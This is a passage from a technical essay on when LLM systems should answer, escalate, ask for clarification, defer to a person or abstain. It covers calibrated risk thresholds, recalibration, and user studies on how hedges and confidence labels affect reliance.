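None of these directly limits selective risk, the share of returned answers that are wrong. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) comes closer by limiting wrong answers as a share of all queries, but a system can meet that limit by always abstaining. If a system answers half its queries, a 10% limit allows up to 20% of its answers to be wrong.

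To limit selective risk itself, a designer can use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, as Uddin and Bauer do for their gate. Given *k* errors among *n* returned answers, the bound is the highest plausible error rate. At 90% confidence, this is the rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors is only 10%. With 100 returned answers and a 10% limit on selective risk, a threshold passes if at most five answers are wrong.

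The order in which the designer tries thresholds also matters, because testing many of them gives each another chance to pass by luck. Kotte starts with the strictest threshold, loosens it step by step and stops at the first failure. Here is an invented example with a 10% limit:

| Confidence needed | Answers returned | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% |
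| 0.85 | 160 | 8 | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.75 | 240 | 20 | 8.3% | 11.1% |

The designer chooses 0.80. At 0.75 the observed error rate is still below 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%. The first threshold needs enough returned answers to have a chance of passing, because certifying a 10% limit takes at least 22 even when none are wrong.

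This also works for a whole cascade. Each step can be a set of thresholds for every model, as long as the designer fixes the order of the steps before looking at the calibration results. The count of wrong answers then covers everything the cascade returns, including answers to impossible queries.

### Different thresholds for different queries

A system can meet a limit on its overall error rate while giving one group of users much worse answers. Suppose it returns 900 answers to easy queries, of which 5% are wrong, and 100 to hard ones, of which 35% are wrong. The overall error rate is 8%. If hard queries later make up 30% of the answers, the overall rate rises to 14%, even though the models haven't changed.

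In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that with a single calibrated threshold, risk exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups shifted. They set a separate threshold for each subject and difficulty level. On ARC Challenge, a science test, this eliminated violations for two of their three models, but coverage, the share of questions answered, fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

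Separate thresholds for each group also need more data. To keep the overall chance of certifying a bad threshold at 10% across five groups, each group can have only a 2% chance. Certifying a 10% error limit then takes at least 38 error-free answers in each group, instead of 22.

The kind of output can matter as much as the subject. In *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*, Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026) at Amazon used a small model to fill in product details such as size or material. The model could abstain by replying that no value applied. Its confidence score was good at finding errors in numbers, with an AUROC of 0.86, but less so for text, at 0.72. The score was also less reliable for judging abstentions, but about 88% of those were correct. The best policy therefore kept all abstentions and escalated only low-confidence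 values, with a separate threshold for each type of detail.

A designer should probably start with one threshold and split it only where error rates clearly differ between groups of queries and each group has enough labeled queries.

### Splitting the data and choosing the thresholds

The amount of calibration data affects how often a guarantee fails. *RouteNLP* (2026) reports failure rates of 7.2% with 100 calibration queries, 5.8% with 250, 4.2% with 500 and 3.9% with 1,000, and uses 500 as a compromise. A reasonable plan for a new product might use 2,500 labeled queries:

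1. **Collect a random sample of real queries.** Run every model on all of them, including queries that the live system would decline. At the prices in the treaty example, this costs about $278, not counting the work of producing the correct answers.
2. **Split the sample into four parts.** Put 1,000 queries in the first part and 500 in each of the others. Keep near-copies and queries from the same conversation together, so that the later parts are a fair test.
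3. **Fit the scores on the first part.** This includes training any router and fitting a Platt curve for each model.
4. **Choose candidate thresholds on the second part.** Use the costs of errors, abstentions and model calls to find good settings for the whole cascade, and order them from strictest to loosest.
5. **Calibrate on the third part.** Work through the settings in order and stop at the first one that fails. Any setting that passed before that is acceptable, so choose the one with the lowest expected cost.
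6. **Check the result on the fourth part.** Do this once. If the designer uses the result to adjust the thresholds, this part is no longer an independent test.

Smaller teams can merge the first two parts, but they have to keep the calibration queries separate. If they use the same queries to choose a threshold and to certify it, the certificate is unreliable.

### Recalibrating after a change

A guarantee applies only to queries and models like those used for calibration. When Kotte moved calibrated thresholds from one dataset to another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Changing the prompt can also break the guarantee, though Salem and colleagues found that recalibration can restore it.

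A threshold can also stop working when the model changes. *Continual Calibration* (2026) found that an old threshold can fail badly after fine-tuning, but that a newly calibrated one works for the same fine-tuned model. The model's accuracy may look fine throughout, as Switchcraft's did when its abstention stopped working on new data.

How much work recalibration takes depends on what changed:

| Change | What the team can keep | What it has to redo |
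|---|---|---|
| A provider updates one model | Queries and correct answers | Run that model again, refit its scores and recalibrate |
| The team adds a model | Queries and correct answers | Run the new model, retrain the router if necessary and recalibrate |
| The team changes the prompt | Queries and correct answers | Run every affected model again, refit the scores and recalibrate |
| New kinds of users arrive | Possibly the router | Collect and label new queries, then refit the scores and recalibrate |

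Changes in users are the hardest to notice because no one announces them. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested ways to detect changes in systems that choose from a fixed list of decisions. When the mix of correct decisions changed, every method that monitored confidence missed it. A simple statistical test of how often the system made each decision detected 95% to 99% of these changes. For example, if a support assistant normally classifies 10% of requests as fraud and that share rises to 20%, the team should label a new sample even if average confidence hasn't changed.

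Until the new labels are ready, the system can use a stricter threshold. The same study calibrated one threshold on ordinary queries and another on queries chosen to imitate a change, and using the stricter of the two led to the fewest violations. The researchers noticed this only after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation.

Frequent recalibration increases the risk of certifying a bad threshold at some point. At 90% confidence, each calibration has up to a 10% chance of certifying a threshold that breaks the limit. If a team recalibrates every month with new queries, the chance of at least one bad threshold in a year could be as high as 72%. At 99% confidence, it is at most about 11%, but certifying a 10% limit takes at least 44 error-free answers instead of 22.

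## Choosing what to do with a query that no model can be trusted on

When every model is likely to fail on the treaty question, the best response depends on the reason. The user may not have said which countries are involved. The models may have learned an old tax rate, or they may have the right rate but get the sum wrong. They may fail to work out which treaty takes priority. Even a correct analysis may need a tax adviser's approval before the user files a return. A larger model might get the sum right or work out which treaty takes priority, but it would still need the user to say which countries are involved.

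### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

The router that Peale and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 separates reducible error, which a stronger model would remove, from irreducible error. A confidence score gives only the total of the two, so the router needs several people's labels for each calibration query.

Suppose a small model sorts customer messages into refund requests and complaints, and ten people also label each message. The model handles Portuguese badly and gives each label a 50% chance on Portuguese messages. The ten people agree on every one of these, labeling half of them refund requests and half complaints. The model also gives 50% to messages that both complain and ask for money back, but five people choose each label for these. With only one person's label per message, the two groups would look the same, with half labeled refund requests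 and half complaints. From all ten labels, we can tell that a better model could sort the Portuguese messages perfectly, but no model could match people's labels on the mixed messages more than half the time.

Answering costs both parts of the error. Escalating costs the irreducible part plus the price of the stronger model, and abstaining costs a fixed penalty. Here an error costs 1, escalation 0.05 and abstention 0.30 (the figures are invented):

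| Messages | Reducible error | Irreducible error | Answer | Escalate | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear English | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.02** | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Portuguese | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | **0.05** | 0.30 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | **0.30** |

The router answers when the total error is low, escalates when the reducible part is large, and abstains when the total error is large and mostly irreducible. If the penalty for abstaining were 0.60, the small model should answer the mixed messages too, because escalating would add a penalty without removing any error.

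On artificial data, this router clearly beat one that escalated whenever total uncertainty was high. On three real datasets, one of photographs and two of sentence pairs, it did little better once the small model was calibrated. This may be because the router groups queries by the small model's preferred label and its confidence, which would put the Portuguese and mixed messages in the same group and average them. In another artificial test, Peale and colleagues found that ten groups based on the input allowed better routing than 30 based on the model's predictions. For the customer messages, a designer could group by language.

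Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what the system can do. A larger model can't resolve a customer's mixed message, but the system could ask whether they want their money back. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) makes this point, drawing on earlier work by Kirchhof and colleagues. A system should therefore consider questions, searches and human help before it abstains.

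### Finding the cause of the doubt

Models are poor at identifying why they are uncertain. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested models on 650 queries, of which 250 lacked a necessary document, 250 were ambiguous, and 150 were too hard for the model even with the right documents. Models had to choose between searching, asking the user and reasoning step by step. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, chose correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. Always asking the user would have been correct 38% of the time.

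Llama 3 70B came close to doing that. It recognized 97% of the ambiguous queries, 12% of those with a missing document and 2% of those that were too hard. In one example, the user clearly asks for a yoga class in New York, but the search returned a document about London, so the model asks whether the user meant London. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A designer should still test whether a model treats clear queries as ambiguous when the problem lies elsewhere.

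Liu and colleagues propose a more indirect method. The model writes the follow-up question that it needs answered, and the system looks at what kind of answer would fit:

- If the answer is a fact, the system searches for it.
- If several answers would fit, it asks the user.
- If the follow-up only repeats the original query, the model needs to reason for longer.

The system needs to search for the answer to "What is the current rate under this treaty?", but it has to ask the user "Which country do you live in?"

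The samples that a system draws for semantic entropy can also help show why a model is uncertain. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025), a second model reads roughly ten answers and tries to identify why they differ. When the first model was asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. These answers differed because the question was ambiguous, not because the model lacked the facts. When it was asked how a flashlight converts energy, half the answers started with electrical energy and half with chemical energy, because the model was uncertain about what a battery stores.

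To check these diagnoses, Nan and colleagues clarified the questions and sampled answers again. The answers then agreed much more on the questions the second model had labeled ambiguous, but hardly more on those it had attributed to a gap in knowledge. The method works only when answers disagree, so it can't diagnose an error that the model repeats every time, such as an outdated tax rate.

### Asking the user

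Models rarely ask clarifying questions on their own. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models recognized well over half of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But when models were just given the questions, even those that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding retrieved documents made clarifying questions even less common, although an article about the film *Annie* can't show which version the user means. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are no longer current.

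One remedy is to have agents rate the request separately from their own confidence. Matsnev had agents report two numbers before each action: their confidence in the action, and how incomplete the user's request was. If the incompleteness score was at least 0.5, the agent had to ask the user. The tests used shopping and household tasks, half of them with a detail such as color removed. On average, agents that reported both numbers were much better at asking when, and only when, they needed to than agents that reported a single confidence score.

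The results varied widely by model, though. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked questions about 83% of the incomplete requests, and GPT-5.1 did so for 11%. The extra assessment also seems to have taken some attention away from the task, since the average share of tasks completed fell from 27.8% to 27.0%.

Clarifying questions can become an easy way to avoid answering. The labeling instructions in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warn against this and say the right response is that the system can't answer if no realistic clarification would resolve the problem. Sometimes the system can cover every reading in one answer. For example, "Borden until July 1920, then Meighen" is shorter than a clarifying question. This gets harder with more readings, and Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions averaged more than four each.

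### Supplying facts, calculations and more reasoning

Escalating to a larger model doesn't help when no model has learned the necessary fact, as with most of the PopQA questions. In Pishehvar and colleagues' preliminary test, the large model answered 28% of questions correctly and the small one 12%. Escalation would therefore have fixed only 16 of the small model's 88 errors per hundred questions, and most of the rest needed a search.

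The researchers first had to rule out a simpler explanation. Their software was grading only the last sentence of each response, which cut the measured accuracy to 4% and 12%. It marked one response wrong even though the first sentence correctly identified George Rankin as a politician.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a way to add search to a system with calibrated thresholds, in which one model judges whether another model's answer is right. The judge gives a verdict if it is confident. Otherwise it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it abstains and marks the case for a person. With a 20% error limit, one judge could settle about 45% of TriviaQA cases without searching. Adding search let the system return substantially more verdicts within the same limit.

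However, a system that searches only when it is unsure will miss the outdated tax rate. *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (2026) reports a similar problem with questions about past conversations. A router kept nearly all of them on the small model, which gave confident but wrong answers until it could look up stored exchanges. That access raised its score by 15 points, at 96% less than the large model's cost. The system should therefore search every time for facts that change, such as tax rates and prices, whatever the confidence score. Abbas and colleagues recommend checking whether a request needs current evidence before choosing a model, and warn that a retrieved document may itself be out of date.

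Calculations are simpler to handle. Both models in Pishehvar and colleagues' paper failed on about a third of the artificial arithmetic problems, which any calculator could solve. For the pension, a model still has to find the right amount and rate, but a tool can do the multiplication.

More computation helps when a model has the necessary information but hasn't worked out the answer, as with most of the competition mathematics problems that direct attempts got wrong in Yang and colleagues' study. It is less dependable when the model lacks the facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models without search and found that longer reasoning did not reliably make them more accurate.

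More reasoning could even make the answers worse. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned more on one test, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer with less reasoning. In one case it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, and it invented details to support the date. A system that orders more reasoning for every doubtful answer may therefore turn good abstentions into wrong answers.

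### Referring the query to a person

Researchers call the decision to hand a case to a person "learning to defer". Madras and colleagues studied it in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes the usual setup as one model, one person, and a rule learned from past cases where both the correct answer and the person's decision are known. A good rule refers the cases that the person is likely to handle better than the model. Low model confidence alone is a poor guide, because the person may find the same cases hard.

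The rule also has to account for reviewers' limited time. Suppose giving no answer costs $2. A reviewer spends ten minutes on each query, which costs $1, and every ten minutes of waiting costs the user 20 cents. If nobody else is waiting, a referral costs $1.20 and is better than no answer. With nine queries ahead, the user waits 100 minutes and the referral costs $3, so the system should decline to answer.

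Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, also count the delay that each referral causes for later ones. If *M* is the full cost of a referral and *E* the cost of an error, their system refers a query when the model's chance of being right is below

1 − *M*/*E*.

With *E* at $5, the threshold is 76% when a referral costs $1.20 and 40% when it costs $3. When the queue is full, the system returns the model's answer even if it is doubtful, because the design has no option to abstain. A real product should add that option or offer to reply later.

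Such a system gets feedback on whether the model was right only when it refers a query. If it overestimates the model's accuracy early on, it may stop referring that kind of query and never correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in.

They also assume that the experts are always right. In the example with an empty queue, referring a query to a reviewer who is wrong more than 16% of the time is worse than giving no answer. Peale and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a random draw from the labels that people would give. On the mixed customer messages, where people split evenly, one more opinion doesn't help to choose a label. If 80% of people would choose "refund", one reviewer agrees with another randomly chosen person 68% of the time, and the majority of three reviewers does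 so 74% of the time.

Long queues can affect quality as well as speed. The mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026) predicts that busy reviewers will check fewer of the AI outputs they receive. A product should record whether a person checked an answer or only passed it on.

### Stopping an agent before it acts

Agarwal and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to add a company called Omega Industries to a watchlist and then buy 150 shares at the market price. The agent should look up the price, $457.23, and place an order for about $68,600. But it could invent a price of $557.23, sell the shares instead of buying them, or order 1,500 shares for about $686,000.

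When Switchcraft predicts that every model will fail, it returns the query to the agent before any model writes the order. The agent can then ask the user or try the most expensive model anyway. The most expensive model would rarely help, though, because all eight of Switchcraft's models failed on about nine in ten of the queries it returned.

Switchcraft uses the same thresholds for every tool call. A 90% chance of success may be enough for a price lookup, which the agent can repeat, but one wrong order in ten would be unacceptable. A safer design would let the agent look things up freely but stop it before it places an order. The system can require a fresh price and show the user the company, the number of shares, the total, and whether the order is to buy or sell. Showing the total helps because $686,000 is easier to notice than an extra zero in the number of shares.

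*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's confidence about whether to call a tool and its confidence in the final answer can be wrong in different directions, so each needs its own calibration and threshold.

### Partial answers, best guesses and the choice of action

A partial answer is useful if the finished part has value by itself. For the treaty question, the system might find the pension article in each treaty but be unable to tell which one takes priority. It can return both articles and say that it couldn't determine which takes priority. An agent that stops before the stock order can report that it has updated the watchlist but has not bought any shares.

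A best guess is worth giving when the user can easily check it and a mistake would do little harm. Someone trying to remember the title of a film will usually recognize the right one, so even a 20% chance of being right may justify an answer. The same chance would not justify stating a tax rate that the user will copy onto a form.

Several causes can apply to one query. The system should check for irreversible actions and high stakes first, since those limit how it may respond to the other causes.

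| Cause of the doubt | What to do | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The next action can't be undone | Stop and ask for approval | Leave it undone and report the completed steps |
| A high-stakes judgment | Refer it to a qualified person | Decline and say where to find help |
| An ambiguous request | Ask one question, or answer each reading if there are only a few | If an error is cheap, state an assumption and answer |
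| A missing or changeable fact | Search for it | Give the parts that the sources support and name the missing fact |
| A calculation | Use a calculator or run code | Give the formula and the inputs |
| A hard problem with all the facts available | Use more computation or a stronger model | Give the steps that passed a check |
| Informed people disagree | Describe the disagreement | Abstain |
| Unknown cause, cheap error, easy to check | Give a best guess | Let the user try another source |
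| Unknown cause, costly error | Abstain | Refer it to a person if one is available |

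## Telling the user that an answer is doubtful

Under the expected-cost rule, a warning is worthwhile if users catch enough extra errors to make up for the time they spend checking and the right answers they reject. The treaty example used invented figures for all three. Experiments with users give a rough idea of the real figures, and show that they depend heavily on how the system words the warning and whether the user can check the answer.

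### How users judge an answer without a warning

People are bad at telling from the text alone whether a model is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

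Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones but were no better at spotting errors in them. One model's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A doubtful answer to the treaty question will therefore look more reliable if the model adds three paragraphs on the history of double taxation.

Access to an AI's answer also seems to discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants who could consult an AI chose "I don't know" less often, even when every AI answer was wrong. In one version of the experiment, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing, so guessing paid only if the chance of being right was above 50%. These incentives did not restore the use of "I don't know". AI advice also nearly doubled participants'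 confidence.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedged wording on 404 people. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one of these groups, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge was no indication of whether the answer was right.

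| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered users' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The group without AI did best, but mainly because this AI was wrong half the time.

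Random hedges can help because they make people check. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. They also seem to have become more careful in general. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, they got 44% of questions right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. However, they were less willing to use the system again (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3).

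A hedge should work better if it appears on the answers that are doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then simulated a system that matches its wording to the model's confidence, by keeping only people's ratings of explanations where the wording and the confidence agreed. This narrowed the gap between how accurate people believed the models were and how accurate they were, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

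However, their own answers did not improve. The questions were too hard for these participants and they had no independent source to consult, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did little to help them find the right one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

### Confidence labels, right and wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when confidence labels are wrong. For each of 20 logic puzzles, 184 people answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. The label fitted the advice on eight puzzles (high on right advice or low on wrong advice), was backwards on seven and was medium on five.

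Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the advice was labelled correctly and by two when the labels were reversed. Participants were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice labelled "high". When they had started with a wrong answer, they rejected right advice labelled "low" more often than they accepted it.

Real systems will fall between these two results. The researchers call the fitting labels "calibrated", but they are much better than calibration requires. If a system correctly gives a 40% chance to each of 100 treaty answers, 40 are right, and labeling those 40 "low confidence" encourages users to reject correct answers. Only a score with an AUROC of 1 would avoid this. The experiment also had no group without labels, so it can't show how good a score has to be before showing it is better than showing nothing. And because the fitting and backwards labels were on different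 puzzles, differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap between the results.

Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.5 versus 1.9 out of 4). Advice with accurate confidence labels scored only slightly higher than advice with reversed labels (2.2 versus 2.1). User ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a product's confidence labels are accurate.

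### More detail about uncertainty can backfire

A system can express uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of the reasoning, or single words. More detail might help by showing the user where to look. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared the three approaches in a study of 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. The model answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly.

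| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 67% | 65% |
| Doubtful words shaded red | 73% | 65% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the model more. Scoring each step made them check less. They clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when no uncertainty was shown, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. The researchers suggest that the diagram of steps and scores was clear enough for people to feel they could judge the answer from it alone. None of the displays reliably changed accuracy.

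The scores were partly to blame because the researchers deliberately left them as the model produced them, and wrong answers often had high scores. A product that takes its scores straight from a model would have the same problem. The three displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured what warnings do to good advice as well as bad. They recruited 400 people, who answered difficult questions from the American law school entrance exam and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice, one saw it with a standing reminder to verify it, and one saw it with doubtful words highlighted. For the fourth group, the researchers took out the final answer, so that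 participants had to work it out from the argument. The results for the exam questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer, were:

| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

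Highlighting helped people reject bad advice, but they also seem to have rejected more of the good advice. If accepting bad advice is as harmful as rejecting good advice, highlighting is worthwhile only when less than about 56% of the advice is good. Only the reminder improved the balance between these two mistakes by more than chance would explain, except on the bean-counting task. The researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, so even this improvement may be due to chance.

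It is also surprising, since the reminder was identical on every answer and so could not show which ones were doubtful. Each participant saw it only four times, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day will have seen its disclaimer thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is always there.

### Removing the doubtful part

Another option is to leave out the parts of an answer that the system rates as doubtful. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested this on 148 IBM employees. The participants read AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong. They then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could check Wikipedia.

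| Treatment of doubtful facts | Statements judged correctly | Trust in the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Shown as normal | 78% | 3.2 |
| Highlighted | 66% | 3.2 |
| Shown as normal, with reliable facts highlighted | 78% | 3.3 |
| Removed, with a mark in the gap | 86% | 3.9 |
| Replaced by something vaguer | 90% | 3.9 |

Removing doubtful facts from biographies or making those facts vaguer was better than highlighting them. For example, "moved to Paris in 1950" could become "moved to another country in the 1950s", which is more likely to be true. Participants did not rate the shortened biographies as noticeably less complete.

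These results show what a perfect detector could achieve, because human annotators had decided which facts were wrong and the researchers corrected the vaguer text by hand. A real system would sometimes remove a true fact and leave a false one, which users might then trust more because the text had supposedly been filtered. Vagueness also has limited use when the user needs the detail. "The treaty limits the tax on your pension" may well be true, but it doesn't give the user enough information to fill in a tax return. The method suits long answers that are mostly sound and whose doubtful parts are not what the user asked for.

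### A plain answer, a warned answer or no answer

Few experiments compare all three options directly. The closest for language models is the one by Kim and colleagues, because it included a group without AI. The researchers also reported accuracy separately for questions that the AI got right and wrong:

| What the participant saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
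|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 78% | 65% |
| Plain answer, from a system that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| Plain answer, from a system that sometimes hedged | 92% | 44% |
| Answer with a first-person hedge | 89% | 52% |

These figures make it possible to estimate how often a user would end up with the right answer, given the chance that the AI is right:

| Chance that the AI is right | No AI answer | Plain, system never hedges | Plain, system sometimes hedges | Hedged |
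|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | **70%** | 55% | 63% | 67% |
| 70% | 74% | 72% | **78%** | **78%** |
| 90% | 77% | 83% | **87%** | 85% |

For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, like the large model's in the second treaty example, giving no answer is slightly better than giving a hedged one. Both are far better than a plain answer from a system that never hedges. A hedged answer becomes better than no answer when the chance of being right passes about 53%. Above about 74%, hedging does more harm than good, because it leads users to reject more right answers than wrong ones.

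The thresholds are rough. They come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, some of the differences could be due to chance, and participants could search for the answer themselves. People who never saw an AI may also behave differently from people whose AI declined to answer. But the order is what the expected-cost rule predicts, with no answer best below the lower threshold, a warning best between the two, and a plain answer best above the upper one.

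An older experiment with an image classifier also favoured withholding doubtful answers. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people did better when they were told that the system was leaving a doubtful image to them. Also showing them the system's guess could make them do worse, even when the guess was marked as uncertain, and especially if it was wrong. The researchers did not expect this result to hold for every task or type of user.

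People do not always treat a missing answer as neutral. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a test on clinicians in which the AI withheld some of its predictions about a case. Withholding them undid part of the harm from wrong advice, but the clinicians missed more problems and undertreated more patients than they did without any AI. They may have read a missing prediction as "nothing found". The effect appeared among clinicians new to AI but not among experienced users. A system that abstains on part of a question should therefore state what it has not assessed.

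Abstaining also affects how people treat the answers they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised every time or openly held back on some decisions. The advice was always sound, and the researchers chose at random when to withhold it. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice from the AI that sometimes held back, apparently because they found it less tiring to deal with, while those who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less. A tool for tax advisers can therefore probably abstain more freely than one for the general public.

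Users dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 responses each, including right answers, wrong answers and, for most groups, refusals. People were most satisfied with right answers and least satisfied with refusals, although they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. People also didn't take refusals as a sign of care, since they rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

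The questions came from a public test set, so wrong answers had no consequences for the participants. Someone who has paid a tax penalty because of a wrong answer might rank the three differently. But many products are tuned on the same kind of instant rating, which will make them more likely to guess.

### The case for showing doubt

The main argument for disclosing doubt is that users know what an error would cost them. In the earlier example, where curious users would lose $1 from an error and others would lose $5, a plain answer from the large model cost $1.90 on average. Treating the two groups separately cut this to $1.33.

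A warning can do even better, and it doesn't require knowing which users are merely curious. Suppose the curious users ignore it, while the others each spend 20 cents' worth of time checking and catch half the errors. The cost is then $0.70 for each curious user and $1.80 for each of the others, an average of $1.25.

However, this argument depends on the users who need to check doing so, and on their having somewhere to check. If they catch only 30% of errors, the average rises to $1.55, which is worse than treating the groups separately but still much better than a plain answer. The participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could recognise doubtful answers but had no way to correct them, and scores for each step led people to check less. The argument therefore supports warnings that make checking easy much more than it supports displaying a number.

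Honesty is another argument for telling the user. If the system estimates a 40% chance that its answer is right but returns a fluent, confident paragraph, it leaves the user with a false belief that the company could have corrected. Opponents can answer that an unreliable estimate may also mislead, and that everyone already knows chatbots make mistakes. But users who know that some answers are wrong still don't know that this particular answer is probably wrong.

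### The case against

Warnings become less effective when they are too common. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the confidence score flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Of the 250 warnings, 180 are on right answers, so users will soon learn that most warnings are false alarms.

The designer can respond by warning less often. A stricter threshold might flag 30% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. That gives 48 warnings, 30 of them on wrong answers, but leaves 70 wrong answers without one. Users might then take the absence of a warning as a guarantee. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is mildly reassuring, since people who had seen some hedges were more careful with plain answers too. But half of all answers in that experiment had hedges, and a rare warning may not have the same effect.

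Warnings also make people reject some right answers, which is a second objection to them, but the harm depends on which answers carry the warnings. With first-person hedges, people's accuracy fell by three percentage points, from 92% to 89%, on questions that the AI got right, and rose by eight points on those it got wrong. With impersonal hedges, it fell by 12 points and rose by 15. Both kinds of hedge are worth using on answers that are probably wrong. The objection is much stronger against hedging every answer, as some cautious models do.

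Critics can also argue that the scores are too poor to show. Backwards labels wiped out nearly all the benefit of the advice in the puzzle experiment, and a product whose scores have an AUROC of 0.6 will show many such labels. One reply is that a system that already uses a score to choose between models is relying on it anyway, and hiding the score does not make it more accurate. This is only partly convincing, because a bad score in a router may waste a few cents, whereas a "high confidence" label on a wrong tax rate can persuade someone to use that rate.

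A sensible compromise is to warn about doubtful answers and leave the others unlabeled. This avoids false "high confidence" labels, which are the more dangerous mistake. If the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, the system can still warn on other grounds, such as a failed search, a missing document or two sources that disagree.

The commercial objection is that users prefer a system that sounds sure and may leave for a competitor that guesses. The satisfaction ratings support this, as does users' lower willingness to reuse a system that hedges. Companies that sell to businesses have some protection because their customers can measure errors, but companies that offer free consumer products do face this pressure. No experiment here followed users long enough to see whether they come to value the warnings.

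### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

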